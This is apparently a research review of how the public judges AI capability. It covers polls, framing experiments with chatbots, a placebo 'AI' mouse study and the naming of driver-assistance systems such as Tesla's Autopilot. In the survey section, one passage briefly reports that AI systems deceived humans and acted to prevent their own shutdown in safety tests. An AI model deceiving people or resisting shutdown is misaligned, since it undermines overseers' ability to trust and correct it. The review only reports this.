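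People who distrust AI companies can still overestimate what their products do, because doubting a company's motives doesn't require knowing how its product works. For example, someone may think that OpenAI cares only about money and still believe that ChatGPT takes its legal advice straight from a database of statutes.

The surveys suggest that many people distrust AI companies and also believe in the database. In a CNN poll from June 2026, 69% of Americans trusted companies developing AI tools "a little" or "not at all". If that figure and Searchlight's 45% both hold for the same population, at least 14% of Americans hold both views, because the two figures add up to 114%. If the views are unrelated, about 31% hold both. These numbers are rough because the polls were ten months apart.

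The UK survey allows a firmer calculation because the answers come from one sample. In it, 70% were worried about the risks of chatbots, and at least 63% trusted their accuracy on each of the five topics, which ranged from public services to legal matters. So on each topic, at least 33% of the sample must have been both worried and trusting. Worry about risks isn't quite the same as distrust of companies, but the overlap shows that we can infer little from a negative mood about whether people believe what a chatbot writes.

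In Pew's survey, adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%.

### Where the public underestimates AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested how well US adults knew what AI can do. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 people between September 29 and October 5, 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. It asked whether AI already had each of various abilities, would gain it within a given number of years, or never would, and scored the answers out of 16. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. The middle group's scores are weaker than they look, because someone who tossed a coin to decide whether AI could already do each thing would average 8.

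Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it couldn't run a successful company. But just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. AI systems had already done both in safety tests, so most of the public underestimated these abilities. The results depend heavily on which abilities people were asked about, and a quiz about whether chatbots can cite court cases reliably might have shown more overestimation.

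High scorers were more afraid of advanced AI than low scorers. For example, 79% of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to hold views similar to those of low scorers, so the many polls that ask people to rate their own understanding may not measure it well.

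The clearest measurement of underestimation comes from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

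All three groups were probably too cautious. The institute also asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Experts guessed 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast for December. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from that length to eight hours by around October 2026. That date is rough because METR measured the doubling time at 50% success and on a harder set of tasks, but it is far earlier than 2037.

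Over the short term, the public did almost as well as the experts. The large gap appeared only when people had to extend the trend over several years.

### Experts and the public

Most comparisons of experts with the public are about whether AI will be good for people, and experts are much more optimistic that it will be. In the same forecasting survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. But roughly two thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes research led from RWTH Aachen University in Germany that also found experts more optimistic.

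The experts' answers here are not necessarily correct, because people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it, and many of those careers now pay very well. But experts have an advantage on narrower questions about what a system can do, because they are more likely to have tested it.

Public expectations of job losses from AI are higher than experts' on some questions and lower on others. In surveys Pew conducted in 2024, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. These answers combine a belief about what machines will be able to do with a guess about what employers will decide, so a wrong answer wouldn't show which of the two was mistaken.

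Programmers use AI heavily and can often check its work by running it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. Only 3% trusted it highly. The respondents came largely from the website's own audience, so they may not represent the profession. Still, the figures suggest that a company can't infer from its sales that customers believe its claims.

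### Accurate beliefs go out of date

Those developers answered in mid-2025, when the best agents had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about two hours. A developer who judged the tools accurately then but hasn't looked since would now be badly wrong. If that task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year.

Survey answers go out of date just as quickly. Pew collected its answers in February 2026 and published them in June, and at that rate the horizon more than doubles between those dates. The UK survey took place in December 2025 and its report is dated July 2026, by which time the horizon would have almost quadrupled. A reader who compares the answers with what AI can do at publication will think people underestimated it more than they did when they answered.

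Even specialists have trouble keeping up. The 12-hour result that made Cotra doubt her January 2026 forecast came from a model released two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for the result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so people who followed the subject closely still could not have known the model's horizon precisely.

Some beliefs about AI go out of date faster than others. The belief that chatbots sometimes make things up was true in 2022 and still is, but the belief that AI can't do a day's programming by itself, which was true in early 2025, is now often false. Progress is also uneven. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were weaker on tasks that need judgment and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Someone who hears that AI has improved tenfold and assumes this applies to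 every task will overestimate it.

The public seems to be revising its views slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The average rating rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but by only 0.07 among the public.

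About seven in ten of the Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within the next year. They will learn about AI's progress from the news, friends and advertising rather than by trying it. An accurate advertisement could bring their beliefs closer to the truth, because the product they remember or imagine is worse than the one on sale.

### Why polls can't isolate the effect of marketing

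None of these surveys supports blaming the companies for the 45% who believe in the database. Each of the opinion polls is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers interviewed a group of people at one point in time, and none reports which AI ads its respondents had seen.

A poll that links people's views on AI to company claims still can't show that the claims caused those views. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the 17% of adults who were content for expert-level AI to go ahead under current conditions were more likely than others to get their information from AI companies. The companies may have persuaded them, or people already enthusiastic about AI may seek out what the companies publish. This group was also younger, more male and more likely to work in technology, and 40% of them used AI tools every day. Any of these differences could explain their views without any influence from the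 companies' claims.

Personal use changes beliefs. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot, and participants in every condition rated it as more competent and useful over time. Fiction may also shape beliefs, since many people associate AI first with robots and films.

Panel data would help to sort this out, because surveying the same people repeatedly shows who changed their mind and whether they did so before or after an event. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues used a panel to study Dutch news coverage of ChatGPT in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). They surveyed people in four waves between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. They also analyzed 2,056 articles and estimated how much of the coverage each respondent had seen, based on the outlets they said they read.

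People with more news exposure learned of ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey wave, compared with 45% with low exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how large or how positive people expected ChatGPT's effect on society to be. This suggests that news coverage can make a product known without changing what people think of it. The finding comes from ChatGPT's first year and concerns news and social impact, so advertising could still affect beliefs about capability.

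*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes another panel, a US survey with six waves between September 2024 and July 2025 that covered AI use, attitudes, knowledge and perceptions. Apple launched its heavily advertised AI features during this period, but the paper doesn't mention advertising exposure, and much of the analysis is still in progress. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports on a survey of state transportation department employees before they received Microsoft's Copilot assistant and again eight weeks later. The employees received training along with Copilot, so either could have caused any change in their expectations.

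A panel still can't separate the effect of an ad from the effects of an article and the app itself if people see the ad, read the article and install the app in the same week. Researchers need a natural experiment, in which some people see more advertising than others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. OpenAI's heavier advertising in the Midwest and the South doesn't qualify, because the company picked those regions for having fewer users. The Super Bowl might qualify, because more people watch it in the two finalists' home cities, and advertisers generally buy their slots before they know which teams will play. Economists have used this difference in viewership to measure the effect of ads for films and drinks. The same method would work for AI if someone surveyed people in those cities and others before and after the game.

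Existing surveys are too small to measure how AI advertising affects beliefs about what AI can do. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a poll that has questioned 11 Americans every day since April 2024, partly to compare answers from before and after major events. A week of polling reaches 77 people, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points and hardly anyone from any one city. The poll also asks whether people support AI development, not what they think AI can do. Nobody appears to have published a natural experiment on AI advertising and beliefs about capability, so the best causal evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same system.

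## How descriptions of a model change what users expect of it

People tend to expect more of an AI system after reading a more impressive description of it, even when the system is the same or does nothing. Experiments have found this with chatbots, word puzzles and a computer mouse. Results are mixed on whether people still rate the system higher after using it, and experiments have seldom found that a description changes how well people perform.

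### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, everyone uses the same system, and only the framing, the description they get beforehand, varies. Suppose a researcher gives 100 people the same translation app and tosses a coin to decide whether each person reads that it is the newest and most accurate on the market or that it is an old budget version. Because the descriptions are assigned by chance, the two groups should be alike on average in age, experience and enthusiasm for AI. If people who read the first description rate the app higher, the description is the likely cause. Researchers have used the same method with drivers, introducing a driver-assistance system to some of them as "AutonoDrive".

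Ratings that users give a translation app before trying it measure what they expect, and the same ratings afterward show whether they still hold that opinion. To learn whether people rely on the app more, researchers have to count how often users accept its translations.

In some experiments the system does nothing, like a sugar pill in a medical trial. Any benefit people then report must come from their expectations, practice or a wish to please the researcher.

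### Six chatbots, oversold and undersold

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested descriptions much like the ones AI companies publish. They recruited 162 people in the US through Prolific and gave each one of six models, three from OpenAI (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Each participant first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of other models from the same company.

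A third of participants read a page about a better model than the one they then used (oversold), a third read about the model they used (matched), and a third read about a weaker one (undersold). For example, an oversold participant might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5.

Before using the model, oversold participants rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, and undersold participants rated them at 3.96. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. With gaps of that size, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen undersold one about 62% of the time for usefulness and 68% for intelligence, compared with 50% if the page had no effect.

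Matched participants rated the model's intelligence at 5.33, close to the oversold average and well above the undersold one. Before use, the groups differed only in which pages they had read. Two thirds of the oversold group had read about the best model in the family, two thirds of the undersold group had read about the weakest, and the rest of both groups had read about the middle one. The matched group was divided evenly among the three pages, so its average should fall exactly halfway between the other two, however much each page affects people. It was somewhat higher, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size with 54 people in a group. The result therefore doesn't show that an unfavorable description has more effect than a favorable one.

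Because the groups overlap, the reported gap probably understates the effect of the pages. By the same arithmetic, the difference between reading about the best model and reading about the weakest should be about one and a half times as large, or roughly one point out of seven for intelligence.

One sentence in the paper places the first questionnaire before the landing page. If that order is correct, the page can't have caused the gap. The sentence is probably a writing error, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in perceived intelligence only about once in a thousand experiments.

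### How much use corrects

Expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out in 1980 to explain customer satisfaction, predicts that people will compare a product with what they expected of it, then revise their opinion. Suppose one person expects a hotel to be an eight out of ten and another expects a four, and it turns out to be a six. The first is disappointed and the second is pleased, but after enough nights there they should come to agree about it.

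Morabito and colleagues tested whether chatbot users would converge in this way. Participants reproduced a target image, wrote to an employer about a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, as if the letters were acronyms. One high-scoring phrase for YOLD was "Your Orientation Lacks Direction". The best entry for each task won $10.

Participants whose description undersold the model raised their ratings, and those whose description oversold it lowered theirs. The revisions were larger when the description had been less accurate. Participants given an accurate description also lowered their ratings slightly. After all three tasks, the gap between the groups' ratings had narrowed but not closed, although the paper doesn't report a statistical test of the remaining gap.

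That gap, if real, is more striking because two thirds of the undersold group had used the best model in its family, while two thirds of the oversold group had used the weakest. If participants had judged only by experience, the undersold group's ratings should have been higher.

Clear mistakes may correct expectations faster than a mediocre joke does. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. How much they used it did not differ significantly between errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones, though there was some evidence that the difficulty of the tasks changed how well they expected the tool to perform. Errors on easy tasks seem to have mattered mainly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, perhaps because their initial expectations were less firm.

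### What people produced

Better models led to better entries, but the landing page's description of the model had no detectable effect on their quality. Humor is hard to grade, and GPT-5's scores for the entries agreed only modestly with human raters' scores, about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The scores still distinguished strong models from weak ones, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the description.

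The page seemed to change how people worked on the acronyms. Participants whose page oversold the model sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together, as if they were repeatedly asking for something better. Those whose page undersold it wrote longer messages that built on the model's earlier suggestions.

Oversold participants also submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. On Morabito and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the participant submitted the model's text unchanged, oversold participants averaged 0.32 and undersold ones 0.17. The oversold group had weaker models on average, but the effect seems to require a strong description as well. If only the model's strength or only the page mattered, the matched group would again fall halfway between the others, at about 0.25, but it averaged 0.15.

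This is the experiment's closest measure of reliance. It isn't evidence of overreliance, because a funny phrase can't be wrong in the way a tax calculation can, and the oversold group's entries weren't detectably worse. The effect also appeared only in the acronym task. In the job messages, every group stayed very close to the model's draft. Acronyms always came last, so the effect may have appeared there because the task was open-ended or because participants had been working for longer.

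### What moves a rating, and what that means for leaderboards

Morabito and colleagues then looked at which participants changed their minds about the model. The quality of participants' work barely predicted the change in their ratings. Two much better predictors were whether they felt the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in their own ability to do the tasks with it. For each standard deviation a participant was higher on either measure, the change in ratings was 0.36 to 0.50 standard deviations higher.

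These correlations are weaker evidence than the random assignment. Someone who has just said that the model exceeded expectations is likely to rate it higher a few minutes later, because both questions measure much the same opinion. The researchers reply that the questions used different scales at different times, and that confidence is a judgment of oneself rather than of the model. Quality may also have looked less important than it was, because a noisy measure of quality predicts poorly even when quality matters.

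The paper concludes that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. If voters know that one reply comes from a famous new model, they may vote for it because of the model's reputation.

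This criticism applies less to Chatbot Arena than to most other ratings, because voters there don't see the models' names until they have voted, though a regular user may recognize a model by its style. In the experiment, each participant used one model, knew (or thought they knew) which one it was, and rated it on questionnaires instead of voting between two models side by side. Star ratings in app stores and satisfaction surveys at work are much more like the experiment, and few of them hide the product's name.

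High ratings and high expectations may also reinforce each other. Morabito and colleagues used LMArena rankings to set the reasoning and creativity scores shown on their landing pages, much as companies quote rankings in launch posts. A high rank raises expectations, which can raise the ratings people give in any survey that shows the model's name.

The researchers advise companies to describe their models honestly, because users' opinion of a product improves when it exceeds their expectations and drops when it falls short. This advice suits a company that wants to pleasantly surprise its customers. But participants who were oversold the model started with a higher opinion of it than the others and, as far as the paper shows, still had a higher opinion at the end. A company that cares only about its rating after the first hour would therefore have some reason to exaggerate.

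### An ordinary mouse with "AI assistance"

Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" just have a button that opens a chatbot. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of such labels in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. They had 28 students use the same standard office mouse in three rounds, each with a different description. In one round, the students knew it was an ordinary mouse. In another, they believed that predictive AI was smoothing their movements. In a third, they rested their free hand on a fake sensor and believed that AI was adjusting the cursor to their heart rate and perspiration. The order of the rounds varied from person to person.

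To deceive participants, the researchers invented a model called PhysioBERT for the sensor and staged a small setup error to make the connection look real. None of them suspected a trick, even when an interviewer asked about deception at the end.

Participants clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, measures the difficulty of each movement in bits. In its simplest form, difficulty is log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A target 100 pixels wide and 800 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Throughput is difficulty divided by time, so a person who reaches this target in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. A real improvement in the mouse should raise throughput.

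| Measure (average) | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Students expected to do much better with AI, by about two points out of seven, but their throughput differed by only about 1%, and neither errors nor workload changed significantly. The usability result is less clear, because one statistical test found a difference (*p* = 0.02) and another, better suited to the data, did not (*p* = 0.10). If the sensor had any effect on usability, it made the mouse seem worse. One student complained of having to concentrate on the hand resting on it.

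The interviews gave more indication of a placebo effect. Students described the mouse with "predictive AI" as smoother and faster, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. Others wondered whether they had just had more practice. So a customer might write a sincere, glowing review of an AI feature that doesn't exist, even though a questionnaire or timed test would show no benefit.

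The size of the jump in expectations partly reflects how the question was asked. Von Felten and colleagues told the students about all three versions before asking how they would perform in one compared with the others, so anyone who believed the descriptions had an obvious answer. With only 28 people, the experiment could also have missed small changes in usability or workload, but it rules out any large improvement in clicking.

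### Earlier placebo experiments

The mouse experiment's method came from *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022). Participants in that study unscrambled words and were told that an AI system was watching them through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit their stress, but the system adjusted nothing.

In the second and better controlled of two experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with a supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without, but they solved about 24 (61%) either way. Because people underestimated themselves when they thought they were working alone, the false description made their forecast of their own score accurate, even though they were wrong to think the AI was helping.

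After the puzzles, these participants still rated their performance higher with the supposed AI, but the students' questionnaires about the mouse showed no such advantage. The participants' ratings had fallen by more than a point out of seven from before the puzzles, but by about the same amount in both rounds, so the gap remained. Different questions may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. Kosch and colleagues asked about performance in much the same words before and after, whereas von Felten and colleagues switched to standard questionnaires about workload and usability.

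Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower expectations in a follow-up study, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*. They told about half of their 64 participants that an AI system was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened other people's performance and raised their stress. They told the rest that it improved performance and reduced stress. Both groups expected to do better with the system than without it on a task that involved identifying letters.

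Participants also responded slightly faster when they thought the AI was on, in 604 milliseconds rather than 611, and were right slightly more often. This is one of the few signs that belief in AI can affect performance, though the effect is tiny. It didn't differ between the positive and negative descriptions, so it came from believing the AI was on and not from what people had read about it.

Because some participants may not have taken in the warning, Kloft and colleagues repeated the first part of the experiment online with 90 people who all read the negative description. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected less of the AI than the others did, but on average they still expected it to help them work faster and perform better overall. A disclaimer that users don't have to read would presumably lower expectations less.

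The unflattering pages in the chatbot experiment seem to have worked better than this warning. They named a model participants might recognize, such as GPT-3.5, and showed that related models scored higher. It may be easier to persuade people that one AI product is worse than another than that AI is worse than no AI at all.

### When a description changes what people do

Descriptions can also affect what people think a system is like. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing language models as companions changed the mental capacities people saw in them, but its findings on reliance were more complicated.

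The name given to a system can change what people expect of it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, on the names for systems that make or support decisions. The first compared ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". People considered "artificial intelligence" more complex and more competent than a "computer". In some uses, though, the AI label made people trust the system less and think it less fair. A manager might therefore buy hiring software because "AI" sounds competent, while job applicants object to the software because of the same label.

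These were ratings of descriptions, and people may answer differently when something is at stake. *AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023) reports two online experiments in which participants could use advice to estimate numbers and were paid according to their results. The advice was the same however the adviser was labelled. When participants were told the advice came from a human, they followed it more if the label suggested more expertise. When they were told it came from an algorithm, the label changed what they said about the adviser but had no detectable effect on how much they followed the advice.

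Other labels have changed behavior. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five paid studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when a label described them as learning. The difference may arise because "learning" implies that the algorithm is becoming more accurate, whereas "AI" mostly describes how it was built.

A description can also reduce reliance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal texts with a tool that suggested the next words. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it considered family, work and religion. Participants who saw no chart took 36% of their text from the AI, compared with 24% for those who saw the chart at the outset. Two other versions of the chart, shown after people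 answered questions about their own values, didn't significantly reduce reliance. The chart described the AI's outlook rather than its ability, so it may have reminded people that they were supposed to be telling their own story.

So descriptions sometimes change behavior as well as beliefs. But none of these experiments shows that a seller's exaggeration leads people to accept wrong answers, because they used advice that stayed the same, tasks without a right answer, or help that didn't exist.

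### From the laboratory to the market

These experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. Most participants spent less than about an hour with the system, so nobody knows whether the remaining gap in the chatbot ratings would last a week. The researchers chose the tasks and required people to use the system, and participants lost at most a bonus for a bad result. Someone about to send a contract to a client has more reason to check the chatbot's work, regardless of how it was advertised.

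The chatbot experiment also used old models. The newest date from 2025, and the weakest were well behind by then. A participant who was told to expect GPT-5 and got GPT-3.5 could notice the difference within minutes. If two current models both handle a user's everyday requests well, experience will do less to correct an exaggerated description of either, because the difference between them may show only on a rare, difficult task.

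Researchers also wrote the descriptions and made sure people read them. In the chatbot experiment, participants had to pass a short test on the landing page before they could start. Most people only glance at an advertisement, and many distrust the company behind it. But a real campaign can repeat its message for months, and friends, reviewers and the chatbot's confident tone may reinforce it.

Kristen Berman and her colleagues at Irrational Labs, a behavioral science consultancy, showed 767 people landing pages for four real products with AI features. Some pages used terms such as "AI-powered" and "generative AI", while others described the same features and benefits without mentioning AI. The term "generative AI" significantly lowered people's expectations of how well a product would perform. Mentioning AI had little effect on trust, and it made people willing to pay more only for Superhuman,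 an email product. Only 15% of the participants used AI every day, so enthusiasts might respond differently. Irrational Labs sells marketing advice, and its newsletter write-up of the study gives few of the underlying numbers.

Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people read identical advice that supposedly came from a doctor, AI or both. They judged it less reliable and were less willing to follow it when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) observe in *AI-washing* that companies feel pressure to play down their use of AI as well as to broadcast it, and reactions like these may help explain why some play it down.

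Different comparisons may explain why these findings differ from those of the mouse and puzzle experiments, where mentioning AI raised expectations. The students compared a mouse that had AI help with one without it, so "AI" meant an extra feature. Berman's participants saw the same features on both versions of a page, so "AI" was only an extra word, and patients compared AI with a doctor. People can believe that AI is better than nothing and still prefer a clear promise or a human expert.

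If that is right, a claim about a specific ability should raise expectations more than a general label. The UK's advertising regulator found that established consumer goods usually carry general labels, such as "AI phone". Such a label may do little to make buyers expect a better phone.

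## What product names such as Autopilot led drivers to believe and do

The effects of product names are best documented in driver assistance. Researchers have measured what drivers infer from a name and how they drive after a flattering introduction to the system, and a state regulator has ruled on two of the names. These systems offer partial automation, known as Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times.

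### What drivers inferred from a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about what would be safe to do while a Level 2 system was running (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver answered questions about two names picked at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura.

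In a survey reported in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Autopilot also had the highest share for every other behavior in the survey, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

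The interviewers gave the names without the brands and didn't describe the systems. If they had said "Tesla Autopilot", people might have answered from what they had heard about Tesla's cars or its chief executive, Elon Musk. Leaving out the brand makes the name the most likely cause of the difference. Tesla still had some influence, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018 and some drivers must have recognized it.

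Many of the drivers surveyed were wrong about both systems. Nearly half thought they could take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, although Tesla's manual described its steering as a "hands-on feature". At most a third thought they could do so with Super Cruise, which Cadillac designed for hands-free driving on certain highways, with a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

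Few of these drivers had used a Level 2 system, so the survey mostly measured first impressions. In 2022 IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, and the systems ranked in a different order. Of Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users. Those owners had chosen their cars, so the figures can't show what caused the difference, but months of hands-free driving may well persuade people more than a name does.

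### The same car under two names

The best evidence on behavior comes from an experiment reported in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. They told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive".

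The researchers adapted both sets of training materials from Cadillac's own. Neither version contained false statements or left out important safety information. The DriveAssist booklet stressed the system's limits and showed a driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet stressed what the system could do and showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic except when he described the limits, which he read quickly and in a flat tone. A third of each group read the booklet, a third watched the video, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system.

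After the training, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over, but the groups differed in what they expected the car to do by itself. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking toward the lane. In all eight cases, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would act to avoid a crash, though in most of them it probably wouldn't have. The same group was more confident that the system would handle seven of 18 other driving situations, including slowing down for a toll booth, which it couldn't do. They were also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual.

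Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all sampled stretches | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take over when the system disengaged | 6% | 23% |
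| Knew after the drive that the system didn't respond to vehicles at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it didn't respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |

The differences in hand and foot position were statistically significant. They show that a description can change what people do in a real car on a public road, whereas most of the experiments with chatbots and computer mice showed changes only in ratings. The differences don't show overreliance, because Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel.

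The slow takeovers come closer to showing overreliance, but they are the weakest result. Near the end of the road, the system handed control back without advance notice, and the car beeped and flashed a red light. The gap between 23% and 6% is roughly eight drivers against two. Singer and Jenness tested a cutoff of four seconds rather than five and found no significant difference between the names (*p* = 0.22). The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened their times, and some drivers may have been waiting for the expert beside them to react.

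The form of training had a clearer effect. Drivers who had seen the system demonstrated in person were the least likely to take over within four seconds (*p* = 0.043), and they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched the video. A successful demonstration may leave people less prepared for the system to stop.

#### What the drive failed to correct

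After half an hour of driving, the number of significant differences between the two groups on the collision questions fell from eight to three. The gap narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist group became more confident, rather than because the AutonoDrive group became less so. Before the drive, 27% of DriveAssist participants wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterward 62% did.

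The route gave drivers little chance to test that belief, because the weather was dry, traffic was light and the system mostly worked. The reason for the change is unclear, but Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant drive may have raised people's opinion of the system overall, including its ability to handle situations they hadn't met. They contrast this with a German simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, who gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of a cruise control system. Over three drives in six weeks, their beliefs became more accurate, and the group given the exaggerated description trusted the system least by the end. In a later study on real roads, drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never experienced. Experience seems to correct a belief only when the driver meets a situation that contradicts it.

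In another German simulator study, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave some drivers an introduction that encouraged trust and others one that discouraged it. The group encouraged to trust looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly in an emergency and was more likely to crash. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, which lets drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, so the result may not apply to systems that need constant supervision.

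The AAA experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the tone, pictures and emphasis changed too. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness think this may mean branding can influence people who recognize it as misleading. But the people who found the name misleading may not be the ones who overestimated the car.

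### California's case against Tesla

Tesla has sold two Level 2 driver assistance packages in the US under contested names, "Autopilot" and the more expensive "Full Self-Driving Capability". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began reviewing how Tesla marketed them in May 2021 and filed two formal accusations in July 2022, according to WardsAuto. The DMV dates the accusations to November 2023, probably because it amended them.

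The DMV objected to the names and to a sentence on Tesla's website, which described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla defended itself on several grounds:

- It told drivers in numerous disclosures that they had to supervise the car.
- "Capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates, as its lawyers argued at a June 2024 hearing that Claims Journal (2024) covered.
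- The DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had let Tesla use them, and the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) describes both arguments.
- No reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally.

The second and fourth defenses are hard to reconcile because the name would have to be both a promise about the future and a phrase nobody would believe.

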